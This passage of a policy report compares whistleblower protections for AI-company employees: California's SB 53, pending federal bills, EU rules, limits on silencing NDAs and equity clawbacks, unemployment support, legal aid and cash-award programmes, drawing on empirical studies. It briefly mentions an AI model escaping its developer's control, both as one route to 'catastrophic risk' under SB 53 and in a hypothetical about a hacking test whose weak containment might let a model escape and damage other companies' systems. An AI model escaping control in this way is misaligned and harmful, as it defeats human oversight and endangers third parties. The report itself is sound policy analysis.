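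The second change lets some employees report a danger that breaks no law. The text on FindLaw limits this right to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

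LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human would not count, however large, and that a model that killed hundreds of people one at a time might not either, because there would be no single incident. It adds that other states have no comparable numerical threshold and that New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person. It is also unclear who is covered. Depending on how broadly the law is read, it could include most information security staff or only part of the safety team.

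Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The law does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press.

Luskin's most serious criticism is that SB 53 authorises attorney's fees and court orders but does not spell out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), however, advises employers that staff can seek damages for any harm suffered, and LawAI also expects damages to be available. Both are probably right, because the statute preserves all other remedies under California law. But the first employee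 to sue may have to pay lawyers to settle the point, and costs like that discourage people from suing.

The penalty for retaliation under SB 53 is also small, at most $10,000. Greenberg Traurig mentions civil penalties of up to $1 million, but LawAI explains that these apply to other violations of the law. The law defines the largest developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so for them the maximum penalty for retaliation is less than 0.002 percent of a year's revenue.

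SB 53 can protect an employee sooner than the federal bill can. An employee can ask for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies during the case, by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing would frighten other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If the order keeps the employee in the job, the salary continues and the shares keep vesting, so nobody has to argue about what the shares are worth. For someone with a large unvested award, this could be worth more than any right to damages. The federal bill has no equivalent, and Gitau and colleagues would add one.

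### The federal bills in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former staff and contractors who report violations of federal law, security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses for a danger to qualify.

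The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 (2025) lists no action since. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In November, lawmakers were still pushing to add stricter chip export controls to the same bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The whistleblower amendment will become law only if the final version of the bill includes it.

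The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in June, includes its own whistleblower protections. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Depending on its wording, the draft might have given employees a federal protection while removing a state one. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced AI, grew out of the same framework. The two representatives introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows only its referral to two committees.

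Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not formally supported the new version so far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, and finds that none of the three would override stronger state laws. That removes one threat to SB 53. But a new Congress begins in January 2027, with Democrats controlling both chambers, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

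### The European Union's rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards that each member state writes into national law. Since August 2026, the AI Act has extended the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, volunteers, unpaid trainees and shareholders as well as employees. It also protects people who help a whistleblower, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers SB 53's lack of protection for relatives a real weakness, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI.

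The EU's Whistleblower Directive makes retaliation easier for employees to prove. Once they show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the report caused the harm unless the employer proves otherwise. The directive requires full compensation, though national law determines what that means. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent.

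The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Gitau and three colleagues, one of whom (Koch) advised on the tool, describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. People can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The tool accepted reports about the AI Act for eight months before the EU whistleblower directive began to protect people for making them.

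| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom | What it repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of law | Government, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages |
| SB 53's section on dangers | Staff responsible for critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Legal fees; damages probable but not explicit |
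| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, federal violations, security flaws | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | The job, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, volunteers, shareholders, helpers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer or authorities; the public in some cases | Full compensation under national rules |

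### A dangerous test that breaks no law

Imagine a safety engineer in San Francisco whose company is about to test how well a new model can hack. The engineer thinks the test environment is too weak to contain the model, and that an escape could cause $200 million in damage to other companies' computers. No American law forbids the test. The manager adds one safeguard, which the engineer considers useless. The engineer confidentially reports the danger to a federal agency, and six weeks later the company fires the engineer.

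Sayidali and colleagues raise a similar question about the July break-in at Hugging Face. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

California's general law would not protect the engineer, who reported no violation. SB 53 comes closer, because a safety engineer is probably a covered employee, a federal agency is a permitted recipient, and escape from the developer's control is one of the three routes to harm it lists. But the engineer's estimate of $200 million is only a fifth of the law's threshold. SB 53 would have applied if the engineer had reasonably estimated $1.1 billion, and nobody can predict the cost of a novel accident that precisely.

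The answer might change if the company's published framework had promised a more secure test environment. Running the test would then violate SB 53, and the engineer could report the violation. The engineer might also argue that the dismissal violated public policy under California's judge-made law, but LawAI warns that even lawyers find it hard to predict whether such a claim will succeed. The engineer would have a much simpler case in Illinois, which protects any employee who in good faith reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

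The federal bill would probably protect the engineer too, though the company would argue that adding the safeguard was an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the requirement that the company's response be inadequate, because the whistleblower would have to prove that as well as the danger. They may overstate the problem, since the bill also covers conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" meets the definition. The engineer would need good grounds for thinking the safeguard useless, not proof. Still, the meaning of an appropriate response is unsettled, and the first few claimants would bear the cost of litigating it.

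If the engineer worked in Paris, the test might be unlawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. An engineer who reasonably believed the company was neglecting this duty could report the company under the directive.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider a related case in which a company releases a model that can plan devastating cyberattacks and publicly misrepresents its test results. They wrote before SB 53 passed, when it was doubtful that an employee who reported this would have any remedy. SB 53 now prohibits the largest developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee could report a violation to the government. The law can therefore protect employees better at a company that lies about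 a risk than at one that takes the same risk openly.

A law that protects an engineer from being fired may not protect them from a lawsuit over trade secrets. Federal law allows people to give trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who attached the company's test plans to a report about a danger that was legal might not qualify.

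### Who falls through the gaps

The engineer first raised the concern with a manager, as safety engineers are paid to do. Lawyers call this "duty speech". Ganz and Koch warn that American states don't protect it consistently, so an employer can argue that the employee was doing their job, not blowing the whistle. Accepting that argument would weaken protection for the people most likely to find a serious flaw. Ganz and Koch recommend that AI laws protect duty speech explicitly.

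California's protections leave out contractors, but the federal bill would cover them. LawAI notes that AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but they would have to win that argument before the court considered the retaliation.

The federal bill leaves some staff at independent testing organisations unprotected. A developer may let such an organisation examine an unreleased model without paying it. If one of the organisation's researchers learns that the developer hid bad results, the bill offers no protection against the developer, because the researcher is neither its employee nor its contractor. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

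That wording might still miss unpaid academics and hobbyists who test public products without an agreement. Sayidali and colleagues note that the bills cover only people paid by a company, while the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years. Retaliation against these testers would usually mean a lost account or a lawsuit, and double back pay would not compensate them because they were never paid.

How these laws treat shares matters to most employees at the leading companies. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 for engineers at Anthropic, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Doubling only the cash part would replace roughly a year's full pay for each year out of work. They also write that current remedies may cover only 20 to 30 percent of the harm, which is plausible for someone with several years of unvested shares but not for everyone. They propose naming equity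 explicitly in the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would also count taking back an employee's equity as unlawful retaliation.

### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 requires the largest developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates and share reports each quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These legal requirements are an improvement on a policy that the company can change whenever it likes. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

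The law doesn't specify who should run the channel. If the company's lawyers run it, their duty is to the company, not the person reporting. Ganz and Koch would put the board in charge and let employees report to it directly. LawAI adds that companies can probably identify who sent an anonymous report, especially if few people have access to the channel, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying. OpenAI has reportedly used ChatGPT to look for leakers, so its staff have reason to take that possibility seriously.

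SB 53 lets employees use the company's reporting channel in good faith, but it protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for concern. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could follow the company's procedure exactly and still have no claim under the law's retaliation section if the company identified and punished them.

Nearly all the anonymous insiders in AIWI's collection went to journalists instead. That is weak evidence about trust, because a concern that a company resolves quietly never reaches a newspaper. But it does mean that the American laws protect a route that the best-known sources mostly did not take. Reformers are unsure whether the law should also protect public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues, who include Ganz and Koch, recommend protecting it when other channels fail or danger is imminent. In their own guide, published the same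 month, Ganz and Koch advise against such protection because it has no precedent in the United States.

Official channels also need to be able to act on the reports they receive. LawAI writes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen. They recommend deadlines like the EU's, which require an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months.

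### Whether the laws lead to more reports

The evidence that protection increases reporting still comes from outside AI, and the most useful is Sussek's study of safety complaints during Pride Month. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers uncover 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits, which shows how valuable insiders are but not that legal protection made them speak.

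SB 53 should eventually produce some direct evidence. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists January 2027 as the deadline for the state to begin publishing anonymised annual reports on critical safety incidents. The Attorney General must begin publishing anonymised information about whistleblower reports by the same date. A small number of whistleblower reports in the first year could mean that few employees saw a catastrophic risk, that few trusted the reporting channel, or that most of what worried them fell below the law's $1 billion damage threshold.

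## Limits on silencing contracts, income support and legal aid

A law against retaliation helps employees who have already spoken up and been punished for it. Employees who are still deciding whether to speak have to work out whether a contract forbids it, and how they would pay their rent and a lawyer if the company retaliated. Legislatures can restrict such contracts, and governments and charities can cover some of the living and legal expenses.

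### How an exit contract keeps people quiet

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids an employee from sharing certain information. Employers often put a non-disparagement clause in the same document. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, cite survey data showing that NDAs cover 57 percent of American workers, from 41 percent in construction to 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services. The wording can be very broad. A Weinstein Company contract they obtained covered non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of its executives.

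At an AI company that pays its staff partly in shares, the pressure builds up in steps:

1. The employee joins, signs a confidentiality agreement and receives a share award.
2. The shares vest over several years and may become most of what the employee owns.
3. When the employee leaves, the company presents a second agreement that forbids criticism. If the employee doesn't sign, the company can cancel the vested shares.
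4. An employee who keeps the shares still has to sell them. A private company's shares have no public market, so the employee usually has to wait for a tender offer, which is a sale that the company organises and controls.

Kokotajlo refused at the third step. The fourth step gives the company leverage over people for years after they leave, even if it never cancels any of their shares.

A clause can silence people even if no court would enforce it. Sockin and his co-authors describe a former intern at a large technology company who talked about racism there on a podcast, remembered the NDA, and asked the host to take the episode down. They also report that more than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, to find out who wrote reviews. Most of those suits failed, but an employee thinking of posting can't be sure that a suit would fail, and defending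 one costs money even if the company loses. To use invented numbers, suppose an employee sees a one-in-five chance of a lawsuit that would cost $200,000 to defend. The expected cost is $40,000, even if the employee is certain to win, unless the court makes the company pay the legal fees.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, heard much the same from specialists. For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), it interviewed officials at four agencies and six organisations that deal with disclosures. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs can deter people from reporting. They said courts will probably not enforce very broad agreements, but employees may not know this. Sayidali and colleagues cite the report as finding that sweeping NDAs chill reporting, which is slightly too strong, because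 GAO reported expert opinion and did not measure how many people stay silent.

### Making a clause void, or fining the company that writes it

Lawmakers can make silencing clauses unenforceable. The current AI whistleblower bills in Congress take this approach, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says that contracts that impede its investigations are already unenforceable. But a company risks almost nothing by including an unenforceable clause, and it benefits if even a few employees stay quiet because they believe the clause is binding.

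SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. The SEC can fine a company for presenting employees with a clause that restricts such contact, even if the clause never silenced anyone. This gives the company a reason to leave the clause out when its lawyers draft the contract, so employees benefit even if they don't know the law.

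The SEC has enforced the rule against restrictive agreements since at least April 2015, when it sanctioned the contractor KBR, the first case listed by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. In fiscal year 2024 it brought 11 actions against people and companies that had impeded whistleblowers, the most in any year. The total since 2011 had reached 32 by November 2024, according to GAO, and the largest penalty was $18 million, equal to the stock awards of 12 OpenAI employees at the company's reported average. With so few cases a year across the whole economy, a company that expected to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars might reasonably have ignored the risk.

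Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, says the SEC has since de-emphasised actions under Rule 21F-17. It gives no count of cases, so the size of the drop is unclear. The firm still tells clients to check their confidentiality and severance agreements against the rule, partly because the time limit for securities fraud claims will outlast the current administration. So the rule probably still deters some companies, but much less than if they expected the SEC to act soon.

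Rule 21F-17 also covers only securities law. An engineer who thinks a test environment is too weak to contain a model can't rely on the rule unless the company has also misled investors. Sayidali and her co-authors want Congress to apply the same principle to AI, so that a company would break the law simply by imposing a silencing agreement.

Other agencies have weaker tools. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, won't close a retaliation complaint if the settlement would stop the employee from reporting to the government. In January 2025, OSHA and the Justice Department's antitrust division issued a joint statement on NDAs that deter reports of antitrust crimes. O'Melveny's *DOJ and OSHA Target NDAs that Undermine Whistleblower Protection Laws* (2025) explains that prosecutors could hold such an NDA against a company when deciding on charges, sentences and leniency.

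The FTC can't protect its sources from retaliation, and GAO notes that OSHA has no authority to investigate retaliation against people who disclose to the FTC. The FTC is one of the agencies now looking into OpenAI's safety practices. An employee who lost their job after helping that inquiry would have to rely on state law, such as California's SB 53.

### Cancelled shares as retaliation

The federal AI bills forbid retaliation but don't list the loss of shares as an example. Sayidali and her co-authors propose adding a sentence that expressly makes equity clawbacks (cancelling or taking back shares) unlawful retaliation. An employee would then have to argue only that their report contributed to the loss of shares, not that the loss counts as retaliation.

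This may not have helped Kokotajlo. Retaliation laws protect people who have made a protected report, and he had apparently made none when OpenAI asked him to sign. He stood to lose his equity for refusing to promise that he wouldn't criticize the company later. To cover cases like his, Congress would also have to bar companies from making vested shares conditional on a non-disparagement agreement.

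Tender offers need separate wording too. A company that excludes a critic from every sale hasn't clawed back any shares, but the critic can't sell them to pay a mortgage or a lawyer. A rule could require companies to offer former employees the same terms whether or not they have criticised the company. The rule would matter less once a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, where former employees can sell without its help.

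### What happened when three states narrowed NDAs

The best evidence on silencing contracts comes from *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), which studies three states that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work.

| State | In force from | What employees may disclose | Applies to older agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
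| California | 1 January 2019 | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Yes |
| New Jersey | 18 March 2019 | Discrimination, retaliation and harassment | No |
| Illinois | 1 January 2020 | Unlawful employment practices | No |

The economists used millions of Glassdoor reviews to compare California with other states before and after each law. Comparing states helped separate the laws' effects from those of the #MeToo movement, which was changing what people said about work everywhere. Because California might have been changing for other reasons, they also compared industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rarer.

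Suppose, using invented numbers, that after California's law, average ratings there fall by 0.30 stars in industries with many NDAs and by 0.10 stars in industries with few, a difference of 0.20. In states without a new law, ratings fall by 0.10 and 0.05 stars, a difference of 0.05. The estimated effect of the law is then a fall of 0.15 stars (0.20 minus 0.05). Anything that affected every state equally, or every Californian industry equally, cancels out.

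Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent. The average employer's rating fell by about 6 percent, mostly because firms with low ratings got even lower ones. Reviewers wrote about 8 percent more in the section on a job's disadvantages but no more in the section on its advantages, which suggests that they hadn't just become more talkative.

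Reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves, such as their job title. The 2022 draft estimated that concealment fell by 20 percent on average, and by more for reviews that were more negative or mentioned harassment. People who write negative reviews normally hide more about themselves, so the drop suggests that they had become less afraid of retaliation. It also makes their reviews more credible to job seekers.

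There are two reasons not to credit the whole effect to the limits on contracts. All three laws also protected employees from retaliation for speaking out, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. In the draft, Sockin and colleagues also attribute 20 to 30 percent of the effects on ratings and concealment to press coverage of NDAs. Some workers may have learned from the news that they could speak, or spoken because others were doing so.

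An increase in harassment seems unlikely to explain the rise in mentions, since employers had just lost a way of hiding it. If harassment fell by 5 percent over the same period, mentions per incident rose by about 31 percent, so the effect on the disclosure rate may be larger than the rise in mentions.

Official complaints seem to have moved in the same direction as Glassdoor reviews. The draft found signs of more complaints to OSHA and to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against discrimination at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, found a significant increase in OSHA inspections prompted by whistleblowers in states that restricted NDAs. These inspections are better evidence than online reviews because each one means that someone told the authorities and they acted.

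### Telling employees that they may report

If news coverage explains part of the effect, a regulator might get more reports just by telling employees about its reporting channel. Heese and Leonelli (2025) tested this in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*. OSHA issued press releases about safety violations only when the penalty exceeded a threshold, so Heese and Leonelli compared counties where a violation led to a press release with counties in the same state where the penalty was too small for one.

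After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15 percent. The 554 press releases produced around 400 extra tips over six months before the effect faded. Those tips led to 172 extra inspections, which found 845 extra violations, and injuries fell over the following two years. Casey and Niblett's worry that encouragement mainly attracts weak tips doesn't seem to apply here, perhaps because OSHA offered no money and inspectors can see hazards such as a missing machine guard.

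The increase came mostly in states with high union membership. Heese and Leonelli reason that unions reduce the fear of retaliation, which frees workers to act on what they learn. Publicity would cost an AI regulator very little, but most AI researchers have no union, and those who fear retaliation may already know where to report.

### Unemployment benefits

Losing a job hurts less if some income continues. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more safety complaints about their workplaces after large increases in unemployment benefits. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not mostly baseless. The effect came mainly from firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls. This fits their explanation well, because higher benefits should matter most to people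 who think their employer might fire them.

Dahl and Knepper's *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* found evidence that cutting unemployment benefits discourages victims from reporting harassment. North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance by half after the Great Recession. If victims become more afraid of losing their jobs, those with weaker evidence should be the first to stay silent, so the share of harassment charges that the EEOC judges to have merit should rise. That share rose by more than 30 percent, or 7 percentage points according to Equitable Growth, a research organisation.

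Those two numbers imply that the share rose from roughly 23 percent to 30 percent. If every victim with a strong case still came forward, about 23 of every 100 charges must have disappeared. If some people with strong cases also kept quiet, the loss was larger. This rough calculation assumes that the number of strong cases did not grow. The missing charges weren't necessarily false, since harassment often leaves little evidence that an agency can use.

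Whistleblowers in the United States may not qualify for unemployment insurance, because states generally refuse benefits to people who resign without good cause and may refuse people fired for misconduct. Employers can also reduce their taxes by contesting former employees' claims, and consultants sell this as a service, as Moynihan explains in *Why Your Boss Can Block Your Unemployment Benefits*. A company that fires a whistleblower and accuses them of breaking its rules could therefore also delay their benefits.

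### Whether this carries over to AI companies

The benefit studies should carry over well to AI companies' annotators, but badly to senior researchers. Suppose unemployment insurance pays $500 a week for 26 weeks, or $13,000. For an annotator earning $40,000 a year, that replaces 65 percent of six months' pay. For the employee in the previous section, who loses $1,575,000 in salary and unvested shares, it replaces less than 1 percent. (The benefit and the annotator's pay are invented.)

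Shares may also make employees less willing to report wrongdoing. Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) quotes Shivaram Rajgopal, who co-wrote a study of financial wrongdoing, as saying that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report it. Employees were also more likely to cooperate in the wrongdoing if they gained from it. Safety researchers are in a different position from employees involved in financial wrongdoing, and many joined their companies because they worried about AI, but holdings worth millions would probably still have some effect on them.

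Limits on exit contracts could be worth far more to these researchers than income support. A rule protecting Kokotajlo's vested equity would have removed a threatened loss of nearly $2 million at no cost to the government. It would not have protected the unvested shares that Coxon lost by resigning.

The NDA studies apply less well to AI because they concern misconduct that is already illegal and easy to describe. An employee can write about harassment without revealing how a product works, but someone who warns that a model is dangerous may need to disclose test results that the company can plausibly call a trade secret, and the danger may break no law. California's NDA law had been in force for more than five years when OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to sign, but it protected disclosures about unlawful acts at work, and he wanted to be free to discuss other matters. An AI version of the law would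 also have to cover lawful dangers and specify which technical details an employee may disclose, and to whom.

Such a law might also have side effects. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, studied laws that weakened NDAs in sexual harassment cases. They used data on more than 80,000 venture-backed start-ups, which resemble AI companies more than the average employer on Glassdoor does. Affected start-ups hired fewer women and received less venture funding, but they also promoted more women, and more of their male managers left. The researchers attribute the fall in hiring to the firms' fear of legal risk. An AI company with the same fear might avoid applicants known for speaking up, or show its test results to fewer people.

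### Legal help for AI insiders

A lawyer can be most useful before an employee has grounds to sue. Two of GAO's specialists said that the cost of a consultation may deter employees who want to understand their NDA. A lawyer can tell an employee whether a clause is void, which agency can accept the report, and whether attaching a document would expose them to a trade-secrets claim. A lawyer can also submit information to the SEC for a whistleblower who seeks an award but wants to stay anonymous.

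Several nonprofits offer this kind of help to AI insiders. Psst.org lets technology workers leave information in an encrypted "digital safe", and its legal team can look for others with the same concern so that nobody has to come forward alone. This suits a complaint that many employees share, such as a culture of rushed testing. It helps less when only three people have seen a result, because the legal team may find nobody else to come forward and the company will have few suspects.

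The Signals Network offers selected whistleblowers legal and psychological help and support with their physical safety. Technology workers may need help with safety, since four of the 30 whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied received death threats, and three of those four worked for private companies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology concentrates on legal support.

Charitable money can help many more people when it is spent on advice than on lawsuits or lost income. If a first consultation costs $5,000 and a lawsuit costs $200,000, a fund of $1 million can pay for 200 consultations or five lawsuits. These prices are invented, but the respondents in Kenny and Fotaki's survey reported a similarly wide range. The same fund couldn't fully compensate one employee who lost $1,575,000. A small charity would probably do better to spend most of its money on early advice and keep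 a reserve for the few clients whose employers sue them.

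## Cash awards for whistleblowers

Legal aid and income support can reduce a whistleblower's losses, but an award can leave the whistleblower better off than before. The United States has two main ways of paying awards. The SEC pays for information and handles enforcement itself. Under the False Claims Act, the whistleblower sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered.

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower award programme in 2010, partly to compensate whistleblowers for ruined careers. The Senate committee behind the law wrote that they risk "career suicide" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). But Congress tied the award to the wrongdoer's penalty, which makes the programme hard to apply to AI.

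### From a tip to an SEC payment

1. The whistleblower volunteers original information. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous has to go through a lawyer.
2. The SEC decides whether to investigate. The whistleblower can't make it do so.
3. If the case ends in sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice and the whistleblower applies for an award.
4. SEC staff recommend an award or a denial, and the Commission issues a final order.
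5. The SEC pays the whistleblower from a fund that wrongdoers' sanctions finance.

If the SEC orders a company to pay $10 million but collects only $4 million, the most it can pay a whistleblower is 30 percent of the $4 million, or $1.2 million. The whistleblower would probably get all of that. Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should receive the maximum if it is no more than $5 million and the whistleblower didn't join in the wrongdoing, unreasonably delay reporting it or obstruct the company's own reporting system. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) reports that about three quarters of past awards were $5 million or less. For larger awards, the SEC weighs how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped.

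Most applicants get nothing. In fiscal 2025 the SEC turned down 275 people and made awards to 48. It rejects people whose information wasn't original or whose tips its investigators never used. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme but didn't give the SEC the same information until its investigation was well under way. A federal appeals court agreed that the SEC owed him nothing. Most of the anonymous AI insiders in AIWI's collection also went to journalists, so a similar programme for AI would have to warn people to contact the regulator promptly.

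The totals have varied widely. Wang provides the figures for 2023 to 2025, and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) provides those for 2026.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Awards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

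The 2026 total is more than double the 2025 total but only about a quarter of the 2023 total. A few large awards make up most of it. By August, the SEC had disclosed about $88 million in awards to 25 people. Three of them received $77 million, and the other 22 shared roughly $11 million, an average of about $500,000 each.

Awards look unlikely to return to their 2023 level for now. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026. Even if whistleblowers' tips had led to all of those orders and the SEC collected the full amount, awards at the maximum rate would total about $330 million. An employee deciding whether to report faces a risk unrelated to the quality of the evidence, because awards shrink when the regulator imposes smaller penalties.

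### Suing on the government's behalf

A False Claims Act case starts when the whistleblower files a lawsuit under seal, so the company doesn't know about it while the Justice Department investigates. If the department then joins the case, the whistleblower can receive 15 to 25 percent of the recovery. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone and receive 25 to 30 percent of any recovery.

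The company owes three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. A hospital that overcharged the government by $3 million would owe $9 million in damages. The whistleblower would get between $1.35 million and $2.25 million if the department joined the case, and up to $2.7 million if it did not.

Unlike an SEC tip, a False Claims Act case can go ahead even if the government declines to join it. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* reports that suits the government had declined to join brought in $2.29 billion in fiscal 2025. That was more than 40 percent of the $5.3 billion from all whistleblower suits, so officials evidently pass over some very good cases. An AI regulator with few technical staff might pass over even more. But the whistleblower has to go to court and isn't guaranteed anonymity.

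The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits in fiscal 2025, up from the previous record of 980. Their shares came to a little over $330 million, according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Announces Record Breaking Year for False Claim Act*. That is about 6 percent of the $5.3 billion, far below the usual minimum of 15 percent. The most likely explanation is that many shares were still unsettled or unpaid when the department published its figures.

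The model also carries a legal risk. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) notes that whistleblower suits under the Act face renewed constitutional scrutiny. Defendants argue that the Constitution doesn't let private citizens enforce the government's claims. If the courts agree, an AI law based on the same model would be unconstitutional too.

### What happened when courts raised the reward

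The best evidence that money brings people forward comes from *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), a study of more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. In that period, three appeals-court rulings made suing more rewarding in some parts of the country, by increasing the damages or penalties available or by strengthening whistleblowers' position in settlement talks. The rulings came at different times and bound only the courts in their region, so the researchers could compare affected courts with unaffected ones before and after each ruling.

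Affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits than they otherwise would have. This shows that some people respond to money, but the effect isn't large. It also came from improving an award that was already generous, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of introducing one where none exists. And few employees follow appeals-court rulings, but their lawyers do, and lawyers who work for a share of the winnings may simply have taken on more cases.

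Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, offer more direct evidence on whether to have an award at all. They studied large corporate frauds in the United States and compared health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can therefore sue for a share of the money recovered, with industries where such suits are mostly unavailable. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. The gap is large, but the number of cases is small and health care is unusual in other ways. For example, a billing clerk can see a false claim, while a fraud in a manufacturer's accounts may be visible to only a few executives.

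Awards could also prevent wrongdoing, an effect that counting reports would miss. Nyreröd and Spagnolo consider a 2020 study by Jetson Leder-Luis among the most rigorous on this point. Leder-Luis tracked spending on the types of treatment involved in four large whistleblower settlements over Medicare, the US health programme for older people. To estimate spending without the lawsuits, he built a comparison group from similar treatments that no whistleblower had challenged. Over five years the four cases saved more than $18 billion, on average 6.7 times the value of the settlements.

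He counted only savings on the same type of fraud, so the total benefit of those cases may be larger. But four big, successful cases are a poor guide to the average lawsuit. They also show the value of whistleblowing more clearly than the value of paying for it, since some of those whistleblowers might have come forward without payment.

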